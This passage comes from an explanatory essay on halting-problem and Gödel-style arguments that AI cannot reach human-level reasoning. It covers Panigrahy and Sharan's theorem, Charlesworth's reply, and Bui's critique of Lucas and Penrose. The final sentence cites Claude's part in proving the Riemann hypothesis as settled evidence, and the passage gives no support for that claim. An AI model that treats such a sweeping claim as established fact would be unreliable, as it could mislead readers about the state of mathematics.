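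This is a halting argument, so A doesn't have to pass any of the checks for a formal system. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to systems whose answers involve randomness, including language models. Training A to handle the troublesome program doesn't help, because there is another program that the improved system can't handle. Requiring roughly correct probabilities instead of perfect accuracy doesn't help either. If A always stops and the probabilities it gives are within 0.25 of the true ones, some program provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but A always abstains on it.

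One of their results applies even to computers with limited time. Suppose a program runs A to predict whether the program itself will halt within a billion steps, and halts as soon as A outputs "no". If A output "no" in much less than a billion steps, the program would halt within the limit and A would be wrong. So an accurate A must either run for about a billion steps or output "don't know", while anyone who trusts A can see at once that the answer is "no".

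The theorem is correct, but people may not meet its definition of human-level reasoning either. In Charlesworth's example, Bob could answer a question about Alice's simulation that she couldn't answer correctly herself. If Alice is accurate and Bob trusts her, he can prove his answer, so by this definition she doesn't reason at human level. Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they aren't trying to separate human reasoning from all AI, and the theorem doesn't do so. Another program that assumed A was accurate could give the same proof as a person who trusts A.

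### Rejecting Gödel but not the conclusion

Some critics of AI reject these arguments altogether. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that current neural networks can't lead to artificial general intelligence at any size, but also argues against Lucas and Penrose in an appendix. Bui finds four assumptions in their argument: that mathematics can model the state of the world, that every machine is "born out of a formal system", that truth is a finite and absolute quantity within such a system, and that the mind differs inherently from the logic of formal systems.

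The second assumption matters most, and it fails for the reasons given in the fourth check. Bui also argues, much as Gaifman does, that an artificial intelligence would be something that runs on a computer, not the computer itself. The other three assumptions are less damaging to Lucas. He needs a claim about a mathematician's arithmetic, not about the whole world. Gödel's theorem depends on truth *not* being contained in a formal system. Lucas presents the difference between minds and machines as his conclusion, so Bui would have to show where Lucas assumes it.

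Bui's own argument is that neural networks are "static function approximators" and lack the structure that intelligence requires. The halting problem can't support this, because it limits every program, including any richer design Bui might prefer. The claim depends on what neural networks turn out to be capable of, and Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis a year later is evidence against it.
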